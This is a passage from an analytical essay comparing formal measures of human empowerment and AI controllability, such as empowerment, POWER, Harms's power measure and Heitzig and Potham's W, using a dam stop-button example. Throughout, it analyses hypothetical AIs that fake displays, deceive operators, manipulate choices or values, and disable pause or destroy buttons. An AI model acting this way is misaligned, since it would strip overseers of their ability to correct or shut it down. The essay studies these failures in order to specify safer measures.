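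Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment by what the agent itself perceives, and deliberately avoided a "god's eye view" of the world. That definition is risky if an AI runs the display. In CUT, the AI could show the word "halted" whenever the operator presses Stop, and keep running the dam. The operator's button would control the display perfectly and score 1 bit. The essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, which argues for building AI that maximises human empowerment, concedes that a mirror or a command that echoes its input can inflate the original measure in this way. It recommends measuring the effect on the state of the world, which a verifier with a world model can do.

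The result also depends on how many steps ahead one looks and whether one counts final states or whole histories. If the AI stays in NORMAL for three steps, the dam is either halted or running at the end, so the operator still has 1 bit over the final state. But the operator could halt it at the first, second or third step or not at all, which makes four histories and 2 bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses whole histories. The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, so most practical systems use approximations.

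Because empowerment is a maximum, it also doesn't fall when an AI talks the operator out of ever pressing Stop. The world's influence on a person's actions is closer to plasticity, which *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) studies.

### Averaging over many goals

Another way to handle unknown wants is to imagine many of them. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues defined POWER, written in capitals, to study whether AI systems would tend to seek power. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) summarises it as the ability to optimise reward across different possible objective functions. Up to a scaling factor, and leaving out the reward for the present state, it is:

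POWER(s) = average over reward functions R of the best value attainable from s under R

Foster describes a proposal of the same form, which the economist Kenneth Arrow made in 1995 for ranking sets of options. A person who doesn't yet know what they will want has a reason to keep several options open. One very good option may be enough if their possible preferences are all similar, but if those preferences vary widely, the person needs a variety of options.

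If only the next state counts and each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a person who picks the best of k states gets k/(k + 1) on average. The operator therefore has a POWER of 2/3 in NORMAL and 1/2 in CUT. With rewards like these, the ranking depends only on k. Foster notes that Arrow's measure can also reduce to counting options when every preference ordering is equally likely.

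The modeller can get a better measure by choosing the reward functions carefully. If every reward function gives the same value to a running dam in blue and a running dam in green, the extra colour doesn't increase POWER. If every reward function assigns 0 to a halt because of the harm to the region, and a random value between 0 and 1 to a running dam, the operator's POWER is 1/2, the same as with no stop. POWER can therefore detect the indispensable AI, which empowerment misses, but only if someone supplies a distribution of human values that accounts for the harm.

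POWER also rises when people receive good outcomes they have no control over. Suppose the AI cuts the stop line and then runs the dam so well that every reward function gives the result 0.9. The operator has no choice but scores 0.9, above the 2/3 for a working stop and an ordinary dam. A threshold on POWER would therefore allow an AI to take away people's control if it gave them good enough outcomes.

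Two related measures come from work on limiting the side effects of AI systems. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which penalises an AI for making states harder to reach than they would have been under some baseline, such as the AI doing nothing. Turner and colleagues proposed *attainable utility preservation*, which penalises an AI for changing how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. Both measures originally concerned what the AI could still do. The table applies reachability to the operator instead, with the AI staying put and NORMAL as the baseline. The loss is the fraction of the six states that the operator could be in after one step from NORMAL but not after one step from the state in question.

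| State | Empowerment | POWER, independent rewards | Reachability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORMAL | 1 bit | 2/3 | 0 |
| FAULT, FALSE | 1 bit | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| CUT | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| HALTED | 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| FLOODED | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Of the three measures, only reachability distinguishes an operator who has used the stop (HALTED) from one whose control line is dead (CUT). The operator in HALTED has lost the option to keep the dam running, while the operator in CUT has lost both that option and the option to halt it. Reachability still can't distinguish an honest warning from a falsified display.

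Attainable utility gives a different result. Let the auxiliary goals be a running dam and a halted one. In NORMAL the operator could attain either, in CUT only a running dam, and in HALTED only a halted one, so the used stop and the dead line tie again. The measure also penalises gains, so an AI that mended a dead line would be penalised for giving the operator a new option. Penalising gains makes sense when the measure limits the AI's abilities, which a designer may want to keep from growing. But an AI can take options from people without gaining any itself, so limiting its abilities doesn't guarantee that people keep their options.

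### Controls that nobody understands

All these calculations assume that the person knows what every action does and can choose the right one for each purpose. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* gives an extreme example: some fairly short sequence of characters, typed into the internet now, would give any reader control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Channel capacity includes that sequence among the reader's options, although nobody could find it.

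The unlabelled controls at the dam raise the same problem. Suppose the console has 100 unmarked levers, of which one halts the dam and the rest do nothing. A verifier that knows the wiring would calculate a capacity of 1 bit, because the operator can either halt the dam or leave it alone. We can represent the operator's ignorance of the wiring by averaging over all the wirings the operator considers possible before computing the capacity. Each lever then halts the dam with probability 1/100, and the capacity falls to about 0.005 bits. With two levers, it is 0.32 bits.

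If the operator can safely try all 100 levers in turn, the capacity is again 1 bit, which matches how people's judgments of the case differ. However, the averaged version needs a model of what the operator believes, and an AI can change those beliefs. The averaged version also fails to detect the falsified display, because the operator knows what the button does and is mistaken only about whether to press it.

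Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the mismatch between capacity and usefulness can be arbitrarily large. In their example, a person has one of four goals and three steps in which to act. One AI blocks all four goals but lets the person flip any of seven switches that affect nothing they want. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, so they can produce 8³ different histories, which is 9 bits. A second AI freezes the switches and lets the person attain whichever goal they choose. The person can attain one of four goals at one of three steps or attain none, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment would therefore act like the first AI, providing useless switches and blocking every goal.

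Another possible measure is *goal revelation*, the information that a history gives an observer about which goal the person was pursuing. It has the advantage of giving the useless switches a score of zero, but it doesn't measure whether the person gets what they want. Suppose a person has two equally likely goals, and an interface gives them what they want 90 per cent of the time and otherwise fails in a way that doesn't depend on the goal. The history reveals 0.9 bits about the goal. If the wires are swapped so that each goal produces the other's outcome, the person never gets what they want, but the history still reveals 0.9 bits because an observer who knows about the swap can read it just as well. Empowerment has the same problem, since a stop button that always does the opposite of what the operator intends still scores a full bit.

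These examples use specially designed environments, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 50,000 random states across 1,000 environments, with every outcome a possible goal and no wires swapped. The same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in only 57.8 per cent of these environments. They conclude that a guarantee has to start from whether people can attain their goals, as Heitzig and Potham's measure does.

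Operators can also check attainment from the logs of a deployed system, by estimating how often people get what they were pursuing and comparing that with how often they would have got it by chance. This requires somebody to record what people were pursuing, and it covers only goals on the chosen list. But swapped wires would show up quickly, because people would succeed less often than chance.

### Assistants trained to empower people

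Several groups have trained AI assistants to increase human empowerment, mainly so that an assistant can help without first working out what the person wants. In 2020 Du and colleagues added an empowerment term to an assistant's reward. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the program used the diversity of the final states a person could reach as a substitute for channel capacity. Franzmeyer and colleagues used similar substitutes to train an assistant that helped another agent move through a grid. According to *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, the assistant opened a door for the other agent and, if it planned far enough ahead, moved out of the way. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the entrance to a tunnel because the tunnel offered few options, even though the other agent's reward was at the far end.

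In 2024 Myers and colleagues made the approach easier to scale with *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between the actions a person actually takes and later states, without the maximum over other ways of acting. A neural network can learn to estimate it from examples of behaviour. But leaving out the maximum is a serious drawback when specifying control. An operator who sees a normal display always waits, so the choice carries no information and effective empowerment in NORMAL is zero, even with a perfect stop button. An operator who freely delegates and never intervenes would look as powerless as one with a dead line.

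These early experiments mostly used grids and simple video games. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code. Their method starts from programs that a person (in the experiments, another language model) has already written:

1. Pick a random point in the program.
2. Ask a language model how probable the text after that point is.
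3. Keep the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest that continuation and then stop.

The assistant learns to write the predictable parts and leave the next real decision to the programmer. Ellis and colleagues justify this with an upper bound. A predictable action carries little information, so a person loses little effective empowerment by letting the assistant take it.

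In simulations, a language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. Assistants trained this way raised its success rate by an average of 192 per cent compared with assistants trained by ordinary imitation. A double-blind study with 18 people compared the empowering assistant with a version of the same model that lacked this training and was limited to short suggestions. Participants preferred to use the empowering assistant 78 per cent of the time. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other version, and participants accepted 8.1 per cent of them, compared with 6.2 per cent. They also deleted less of what they had accepted. They rated its suggestions as more relevant 61 per cent of the time, but this could easily be chance in so small a group.

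This is good evidence that an assistant that stops at decision points is pleasant to work with, at least on competition problems. It is much weaker evidence about control, because predictable decisions can be important. The dam's operator always presses Stop when the display shows a fault. An assistant trained to take over predictable actions would take over that one, and the operator would then depend on the assistant to stop the AI. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) adds that earlier studies mostly paired one assistant with one simulated user, or treated bystanders as adversaries.

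### Acting on one's own values

In 2024 Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a measure that connects a person's influence to what they want. It compares the outcome when the principal, meaning the person the AI serves, acts on her own values with the outcome when she acts on different ones. Her own values are the standard in both cases. If v stands for her values and v′ for alternative values drawn at random from a fixed distribution, then:

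power = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

The outcome d follows from the action a person with values v would take, and d′ from the action a person with values v′ would take. In both cases Harms lets the AI respond to v′ as if those were her values. An AI that reads her mind and ignores her actions therefore gets no credit.

Suppose half of all possible operators want the dam running and half want it halted, and each gives the preferred outcome 1 and the other −1. The averages over both kinds of operator are:

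| Situation | Power |
|---|---|
| The stop button works | 1 |
| The stop line is dead | 0 |
| The AI ignores the button and does what the operator wants | 0 |
| The stop lever is one of 100 unmarked levers | 0.01 |
| The button does the opposite of what the operator intends | −1 |

Harms's measure handles unlabelled controls much better than empowerment does, because it is based on how people with given values would behave. Unlike POWER, it also distinguishes getting what one wants from influencing the outcome.

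A weakness of this measure is that an AI can raise it without helping the principal, because it subtracts what she would get by acting on other values from what she gets by acting on her own. If her own values bring her 1 and other values would bring her 0, the gap is 1. An AI that lowers the alternative from 0 to −100 widens the gap to 101. In the dam example, a false display can even score higher than an accurate one. Suppose both kinds of operator value a flood at −100, and the AI will flood the valley unless somebody presses Stop. If the display shows the fault, everybody presses Stop, so their values make no difference and power is zero. If the display is false, only operators who wanted a halt anyway press Stop, while the others wait and get a flood. Power is then 50.5 for those who press and −49.5 for those who wait, which averages 0.5.

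In 2025 Harms reported a worse version of this flaw. Suppose an AI can see both the principal's values and her action, and it obeys the action unless the two match, in which case it makes the world as bad as it can. In the first term of the formula, the action comes from one set of values while the AI sees another, so they usually don't match and the AI obeys. In the second term they always match, so the outcome is terrible and the gap is huge. People's actions generally match their values, so in practice this AI would ruin the world.

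With the dam's two kinds of operator and a flood worth −100, an honest and obedient AI scores 1 on Harms's measure. An AI that floods the valley whenever the operator's action matches their values scores 50.5, because half of the random comparisons give a gap of 101 and the rest give zero. An AI that maximised the measure would flood the valley for every operator who behaved as expected.

Harms considered removing the second term, but an AI might then respond to ambiguous instructions by doing what most possible values favour, which could include gathering power for itself. He also tried a more complicated comparison that kept a minus sign, and did not think that it captured power cleanly. In the end he recommended discarding the formalism except as a cautionary tale. None of the colleagues who had read it seem to have noticed the problem in the intervening year, although Harms says that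 few people had checked the mathematics closely. (His full proposal also included a term against changing the principal's values.)

### A floor is not a target

Developers could train an AI to maximise one of these measures, or only forbid it to let the measure fall below a set minimum. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* argues for maximising, because nearly every goal requires health, knowledge, wealth or influence. An AI that gives people more of these doesn't need a detailed model of their values. Its designers might get such a model wrong, and people's values may change. People therefore have good reason to want more options, but that doesn't establish which options are worth having, as the example of the useless switches shows. The essay suggests counting only states that people are likely to reach. That seems right, but it requires predicting how people behave.

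An AI that maximises people's options also has a reason to stop people from using them. Suppose the AI earns a point for each bit the operator has at each step. A hundred steps in NORMAL earn 100 points, while a halt after the first step earns 1, so the AI gains by keeping the operator away from the button. Harms noticed a similar problem when he extended his measure over time. An AI might refuse to shut down because doing so would later leave people without an obedient servant. The grid-world assistant that blocked the tunnel made a related mistake. People often give up options to get something, so an assistant that protects every option will get in their way.

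An AI that only has to meet a minimum gains nothing by exceeding it. The condition AG(running → E ≥ 1) gives the AI no reason to prolong the operator's choices, because the condition no longer applies after a halt. But setting a minimum doesn't fix a bad measure. The useless switches would meet a minimum of 9 bits, and the AI that floods the valley would meet any minimum on Harms's measure that an honest AI could meet.

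Better-chosen variables help with both problems. For empowerment, the modeller can compute the capacity from the operator's actions to a few outcomes that matter, such as whether the dam is running and which of several bands the water level is in. Switches that affect neither then add nothing to the capacity. The modeller must again name the outcomes, but doesn't have to decide which of them people should want. For Harms's measure, the specification can set a separate minimum for how well people do when they act on their own values and the AI responds to those same values. The AI that floods the valley scores −100 on this requirement, which is below the minimum.

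Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of their measures is safe to maximise by itself. They also advise against training a system on the statistics people use to monitor it, since Goodhart's law would apply.

A low floor can still let the AI remove most of the operator's options. An operator who can hold the water in any of 16 bands has 4 bits. With a floor of 1 bit, the AI could take away 14 of those bands and still comply. Setting the floor at the number of bits the operator had before the AI was introduced would prevent this.

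## Combining the options of many people

Setting a minimum for the operator's options does not protect anyone else's. An AI could give the dam's operator more choices by giving them control of the pumps that the farmers used to run. Studies of one assistant with one user are unlikely to reveal this problem, but assistants may also work among several people in homes and hospitals, as Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner note in *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025).

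### An assistant and a bystander

A later version of that paper, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tests assistants in a simulated 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk towards a goal square, score a point for reaching it and then get a new goal. The assistant can move boxes and is rewarded during training only for helping the user.

The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each level of ability, and trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. They estimated the bystander's effective empowerment, meaning the information its actions carry about where it will be three steps later, and added this up over each run. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the total was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

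| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered when it maximises the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered when it infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box at any time | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so when the bystander tried to move near the user. The researchers suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise, while the empowerment calculation already allowed for a bystander that moved at random.

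In a separate test, agents had to fetch a key before entering their goal. The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 layouts. Training an assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander scored more points than with the first assistant, but the user scored fewer.

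These percentages are weak evidence of how often real assistants would harm bystanders. The program that generated the 400 layouts placed boxes around the user at the start, so there was always something to move. Comparing with a random assistant also counts some omissions as harm. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner and the trained assistant left it there, whereas a random one would sometimes have moved it. The empowerment estimate also assumes that everyone, including the assistant, moves at random from then on, so it reflects where the boxes are but not what the assistant would do next. The experiment does show that an assistant can take away a bystander's options without any hostile aim, and that this depends heavily on its objective, since the layouts were the same for both objectives.

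Adding people's empowerment together is a weak remedy even when it helps, because the sum can rise while one person loses all of theirs. If the user gains 3 bits and the bystander loses their only bit, the sum rises by 2.

### Counting the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that limits such trades. They start with a single person. A goal is a set of states, so "the valley is dry" is the set of all states except FLOODED. For each goal g on a list, V(g) is the probability that the person would attain g if they wanted it. The AI doesn't try to guess which goal they actually have. The person's power is:

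W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ, summed over all the goals on the list

Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2, which favours reliable choices. Someone who can choose either of two outcomes for certain has V = 1 for both, so W = log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can choose only which of two coins to toss, where the coins lead to four different outcomes, can attain each outcome with probability ½, so W = log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. Channel capacity would be 1 bit in both cases. Someone who faces a fair draw between two outcomes, whatever they do, has W = −1 bit.

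In a revised version, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive this formula from requirements that a measure of power should meet:

| Requirement | What it forces |
|---|---|
| Only the probabilities matter, not which goals they belong to. Higher ones give more power, a goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect their ranking, and an unattainable goal adds nothing. | A sum of some function f of each probability, possibly rescaled |
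| Shifting probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. | f curves upwards |
| Multiplying every probability by the same factor, as a delay does, doesn't change the ranking. | f(V) is proportional to V^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| The power a person has in two unconnected situations adds up. | A logarithm of the sum |

The last step works because a goal covering two unconnected situations is a pair of goals, one for each situation. The sum over all pairs is the product of the two separate sums, and the logarithm of that product is the sum of the two sums' logarithms.

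The mathematics is sound, but the requirements are open to dispute. If all goals are treated alike, brands of soap count as much as careers, which is also the objection to counting options. Preferring reliability would mean lowering a patient's small chance of a cure to make an already likely convenience more certain.

### Why the AI would label its buttons

To calculate V, the AI needs a model of how a person with each goal would behave. In the 2025 version, people sometimes act from habit. Otherwise they favour the actions that look best to them, but make mistakes, which become rarer as a rationality parameter β rises. They hold fixed beliefs about what other people will do, which may reflect social norms. They also expect the AI to do the worst thing it hasn't committed to avoiding. Heitzig and Potham include this last assumption because it gives the AI a reason to make commitments, and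 don't defend it as realistic.

Suppose a person wants either task A or task B, and the AI has two buttons.

| What the AI does | Chance of getting A if wanted | Chance of getting B if wanted | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels the buttons A and B and binds itself to the labels | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Does A at once | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Leaves the buttons unlabelled but secretly assigns a task to each | ½ | ½ | −1 bit |

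An AI that maximises W therefore labels its buttons. W is also suitably small for the operator with 100 unmarked levers, one of which halts the dam. The operator can be sure of keeping the dam running but has only a 1/100 chance of halting it, so W = log₂(1 + 1/10,000), or about 0.0001 bits. Ordinary empowerment, calculated from the wiring, gave a full bit.

### Protecting a person's last choice

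Heitzig and Potham then combine everyone's power:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξW), summed over people

They again derive the form of the sum, this time from fairness requirements. The measure must treat people alike, and adding an all-powerful person must not change it. It must also either favour transfers from the more powerful to the less powerful, or count some losses as too great for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset. The parameter ξ sets the strength of this protection. The 2025 version sets ξ to 1, so each person adds 2^(−W) to a total that the AI tries to keep low.

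If two people have 1 bit each, their terms add up to ½ + ½ = 1. If the AI takes one person's only bit, that person's term rises to 1. The other person's term shrinks as they gain power but never reaches zero, so the total stays above 1 and no gain to someone who already has 1 bit can make up for the loss. For example, if the other person gains 9 bits, the total is still about 1.001.

When people have many options, the AI can more freely trade one person's options for another's. Taking one of a person's 100 options is acceptable if someone else with 100 options gains two, or someone with 200 gains five.

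With ξ = 1, the protection of a person's last bit can fail when two others gain. Three people with 1 bit each contribute ½ apiece, for a total of 1.5. Taking one person's bit and raising the other two to 3 bits lowers the total to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, which the AI prefers. Heitzig and Potham prove in the 2026 version that the last bit is safe against gains to k others, each starting with 1 bit, if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. For ξ = 1, the bound allows only one other person. Protecting the last bit against gains to a million people requires ξ to be about 20.

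An AI that minimises the expected total can also put a person's last bit at risk. Suppose an action would certainly raise one person from 1 bit to 10, but would take another person's only bit with probability q. The expected total is about 0.501 + 0.5q, compared with 1 for doing nothing, so the AI would take the action unless q exceeded 99.8 per cent. The extra aversion to inequality over time in the 2025 experiment barely changes this figure.

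Heitzig and Potham also suggest using the combined measure as a constraint, for example by forbidding the AI from letting long-term power fall below its starting value. But a limit on the combined measure still allows the same trades between people. A specification meant to protect everyone's last choice should set a separate minimum for each person, although it may then be impossible to satisfy.

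The combined measure, P, does fall when one operator takes sole control of a stop that normally needs two of the three operators to press it. Suppose each operator is equally likely to want the dam halted or running. Under the two-out-of-three rule, each gets what they want with probability ¾, which gives each 0.17 bits, and P is about −1.4. After operator 1 takes over, they have 1 bit and the others have −1 bit each, so P falls to about −2.2.

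In a large population the difference nearly disappears, because one vote rarely decides the result. With a million and one voters and the same assumptions, replacing majority rule with a dictator lowers P by only about 0.002 bits. The essay *human empowerment in an ai society* treats humanity's loss of its ability to steer as a form of disempowerment distinct from an individual's loss of agency. A measure built only from individual power can miss this collective loss. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could also calculate the power of groups, which would help detect it.

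### How such an AI would behave

Most of the evidence about behaviour comes from small models that Heitzig and Potham solved by hand or numerically. The 2025 version also describes a trained AI that, in all five runs, fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of a person's way without knowing the person's goal. But that world contained only one human, so the example did not test trade-offs between people.

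If the AI can choose how many options to offer a person, the best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With ζ = 2, someone who picks correctly between two options 95 per cent of the time would get a menu of 18, from which they would pick correctly only 53 per cent of the time. Their power would nevertheless be higher, at 2.3 bits compared with 0.85 for the menu of two. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the AI will avoid overwhelming people, but a designer who wants people to get what they ask for would need a higher ζ.

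The AI may ask people to confirm an order in case they gave it by mistake, but it eventually obeys. For a patient person who errs 10 per cent of the time, the AI asks twice in the 2025 version and once in the 2026 version, because only the later version counts the full delay that confirmation causes.

If a person's power rises in proportion to their resources, the AI divides the resources equally. If power rises with the square of a person's share, so that all the resources give 1 bit but half give only ¼ bit, the AI gives everything to one person. The total, which the AI minimizes, is then 1 + ½ = 1.5, compared with about 1.68 for an equal split.

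**Harmful options.** In one example, the AI can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. If the person could otherwise attain 100 goals, a far-sighted AI provides the pill only if it thinks the probability that they will take it is below about one in a million per step.

**Being switched off.** The AI usually lets people pause it but not destroy it, because a destroyed AI couldn't help them. Suppose a person can attain the equivalent of 100 goals with its help and 90 without. In the 2026 version, the AI keeps the pause button working only if it expects the person to press it on fewer than about one in eleven steps. So it would disable the button for the people most likely to use it, which violates any requirement that a stop always work.

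Suppose the AI opens boxes of switches, and people can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. It hands over the readable ones and keeps the others, because passing them on would delay opening the next box. People gain power, but the AI gains more because it keeps most of the switches.

**Deception.** Two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each attains their goal with probability ¾. If only one does, that person succeeds with probability ⅓ and the other for certain. If neither does, each succeeds with probability ⅙. If their beliefs about each other are accurate, one cooperates and the other doesn't. If the AI makes each believe that the other won't cooperate, both cooperate, and the total, which the AI minimizes, falls from 10 to about 3.6, so the AI deceives them. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs, but say it is unclear whether such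 effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they raise human power by the measure.

To reduce dependence on the AI, Heitzig and Potham also propose that the designer make it plan as if it might stop working at any step, which gives it a reason to keep people able to manage without it. This would help with the indispensable AI and with slow erosion, if the assumed chance of failure were high enough to affect the AI's plans.

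### Who writes the list, and who manages the power

The list of goals affects how much each person's losses count. Suppose operators A and B can each halt the dam or leave it running, but the modeller splits B's "running" into eight goals, one for each colour scheme B can choose for the display. A then has two attainable goals and B has nine. Taking away A's ability to halt the dam raises the total by ½, but taking away B's raises it by only 1/72. The AI would treat B's loss as one thirty-sixth as serious as A's because the modeller counted the colour schemes as separate goals.

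Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a poor or manipulated list of goals can distort the measure. They consider making every state of the world model a goal instead, but then whoever decides how finely to divide the states also decides how much each person's losses count.

The model of human reasoning matters just as much. Suppose the AI will flood the valley in the next step unless the operator presses Stop, and the goals on the list are a dry valley and a flooded one. In FAULT, an operator who trusts the display can attain either goal, which scores 1 bit. In FALSE, the same operator waits and the valley floods whichever goal they have, so W is 0 and the measure detects the false display. An operator who expects the worst of the AI, as in the 2025 version, presses Stop in both states if they want the valley dry. If they want a flood, they expect the AI to withhold it, so they choose at random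 whether to press Stop. Both states then score 0.32 bits, so the measure can't distinguish them. The measure also fails for the trusting operator if the list replaces "dry" with "running" and "halted", since both states then score 1 bit.

An AI that uses an overconfident model of people will overestimate the power it has given them. Heitzig and Potham warn that the AI's training could produce convenient but inaccurate models and "wishful thinking", and they call for independent attempts to break the approach. The modeller should at least estimate people's behaviour from data that the AI doesn't control.

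Even with an accurate model and a fair list, an AI that manages everyone's power itself holds a great deal of power. It decides whose options to give up for someone else's, whether to correct a false belief and whether the pause button works. If that power is illegitimate, people are already dominated in the weaker of the two senses that Bales distinguishes, however well the AI behaves. *Problematizing “Empowerment” in HCAI* (2023) raises a similar objection to the language of human-centred AI, in which people receive empowerment from above after giving up the choice to refuse the technology.

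In Heitzig and Potham's measure, people's goals can include pausing or destroying the AI, so losing those options lowers people's measured power. In their example, the AI still disables its destroy button because the help it expects to give outweighs that loss. A designer who wants people to keep the final say would have to separately require a working way to stop the AI, and let the AI manage people's power only within that limit.

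## Closing the loophole of manipulated choices

A working stop button halts the dam when the operator presses it, but the operator may still not know when to press it. If control means only that outcomes follow people's inputs, an AI can obey every input and still determine the outcome by influencing what people choose.

In the state FALSE, the AI manipulates the operator's choice by using a normal-looking display to keep them from pressing Stop. The button still works, so the access and effect conditions hold, FALSE stays in the viability kernel, and the operator has a full bit of empowerment. Requiring uniform strategies helps only if the operator's goal depends on telling FALSE from NORMAL.

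Carey and Everitt's chatbot shows the cost of this loophole. Half of its users dislike the conversation and half value it, and manipulation reverses what they ask for. Suppose the chatbot manipulates everyone and then does exactly what they ask:

| User | Request after manipulation | What the chatbot does | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes the conversation | Continue | Continues | −1 |
| Values it | Stop | Stops | 0 |

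The average utility is −1/2. The chatbot is obedient, and it is cautious because a forced shutdown is worth 0 to every user. Yet users would do better on average if someone forced it to shut down.

### Requiring vigilance

Vigilance excludes this chatbot, since users who dislike the conversation should ask it to stop but don't. As the section on causal models showed, it also excludes an AI that always floods the valley while the display looks normal. But it allows lies that are rare enough that waiting still has the better expected outcome.

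The condition also allows false alarms. Suppose an AI reports a fault in a healthy dam, so the operator presses Stop and the region loses its power supply. The AI is obedient and cautious, and the operator counts as vigilant because a vigilant person may ask for a shutdown more often than necessary. Carey and Everitt similarly acknowledge that an AI might manipulate someone into being vigilant, if its other actions make up for the harm. A stricter condition could forbid unnecessary stops, but then an operator who pressed Stop out of nervousness, without being misled, would count as having lost control.

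The most serious gap concerns people's values. Suppose the chatbot doesn't interfere with people's requests but makes everyone who dislikes the conversation come to enjoy it. Everyone then asks it to continue, and it does. If the utility function uses people's new values, every user scores 1, compared with an average of 1/2 for a chatbot that respects its users. The chatbot that changes its users' values still meets all three conditions.

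If the utility function uses people's original values instead, the average is 0, and the users who originally disliked the conversation no longer count as vigilant. But this version would also penalise a chatbot whose users came to enjoy it because it was good company. The definition of vigilance doesn't specify which values count, so the modeller has to decide.

### Removing the incentive to influence people

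Another approach is to change the AI's objective so that it gains nothing by influencing the human's request. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong proposed *utility indifference*, which compensates the AI for the reward it loses when people tell it to shut down. As Carey and Everitt explain, the AI then plans its first move as if no shutdown request could come. It therefore has no reason to preserve its ability to shut down, and may hand its work to other agents that won't stop.

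Jessica Taylor's *causal indifference*, from 2016, avoids this problem. The AI maximises

E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)]

R_N is the AI's normal reward, and R_S penalises it for failing to shut down. Each term fixes the human's request regardless of what the AI does, so the AI has to prepare for both requests but gains nothing by making either more likely. This is a special case of a *path-specific objective*, which counts the AI's effects along some causal paths but not others. Here the objective excludes the path from the AI's first move to the human's request.

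Suppose the chatbot's normal reward is 1 for continuing and 0 for stopping. It does best by obeying the request to continue or stop, which gives it a total of 1 whether or not it manipulates anyone. Manipulating users and then obeying them therefore ties with respecting and obeying them, although the first is worth −1/2 to users and the second 1/2. If manipulation brings the chatbot any direct benefit, such as better reviews from users it has flattered, it will manipulate. Carey and Everitt construct an example in which a causally indifferent AI does this.

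Causal indifference also gives the AI no reason to inform people. Suppose a sensor at the dam freezes by accident, and the display looks normal as a flood approaches. Only the operator can prevent the flood, but the AI can warn the operator. Even if the AI's reward for a flood is −100, a warning doesn't improve its score. The valley floods when the request is set to Wait and stays dry when it is set to Stop, whether or not the AI gives a warning. The warning would change only the operator's choice, and the objective doesn't count that effect.

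Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference produces a shutdown-instructable AI, but they must assume that the AI's optimal policies already ensure vigilance. These examples show that this assumption can fail. Causal indifference is also a condition on what the AI is trying to achieve, so a verifier can't check it from the AI's policy alone. A trained system may not be pursuing the objective its developers wrote.

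An AI that aims at the person's own utility has a reason to give the warning. But it may also manipulate people and then try to correct for the effect, as the inverting chatbot does. That works only if the AI correctly predicts how manipulation changes people's requests. If a user is immune to the manipulation, the chatbot still reverses the request, and the average utility falls from 1/2 to −1/2.

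### Comparing people with how they would have been without the AI

Max Harms's measure of power compares a person acting on their own values with the same person acting on different values. He added a term to discourage an AI from changing the person's values. His formula multiplies the power the AI gives the person by the similarity between two probability distributions over the person's values, one under the AI's policy and one if the AI did nothing. The similarity is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

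Harms didn't choose a particular measure of similarity. A simple one takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each possible set of values and adds these up. Suppose that, without the AI, the operator is equally likely to end up wanting the reservoir full or drained. The AI explains the dam's repair history, and the probability that the operator wants the reservoir drained rises to 80 per cent. The similarity is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the AI's score falls by 30 per cent, as it would if the AI had forged a history with the same effect.

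Harms acknowledges that the term would discourage an AI from discussing even the history of philosophy. It might also lead the AI to make people unlearn what they had learned from it.

The comparison also discourages an AI from protecting people against other manipulators. Suppose that, if the AI did nothing, a propagandist would make it 90 per cent likely that the operator wants the reservoir drained. If the AI blocks the propagandist, the operator's values stay evenly split, and the similarity is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. If it does nothing, the similarity is 1. Harms concedes that the AI might even manipulate people on behalf of whoever would otherwise have manipulated them.

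He suggests comparing the AI's policy with one in which it freezes only for the next moment. A person's values would hardly change in that time, so the AI could protect their current values. But this baseline allows gradual manipulation. An AI that raises the probability that an operator wants the reservoir drained by 0.1 percentage points a minute loses only 0.1 per cent of its score each minute. After 500 minutes, an operator who started at 50 per cent is certain to want it drained.

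### Keeping future goals open

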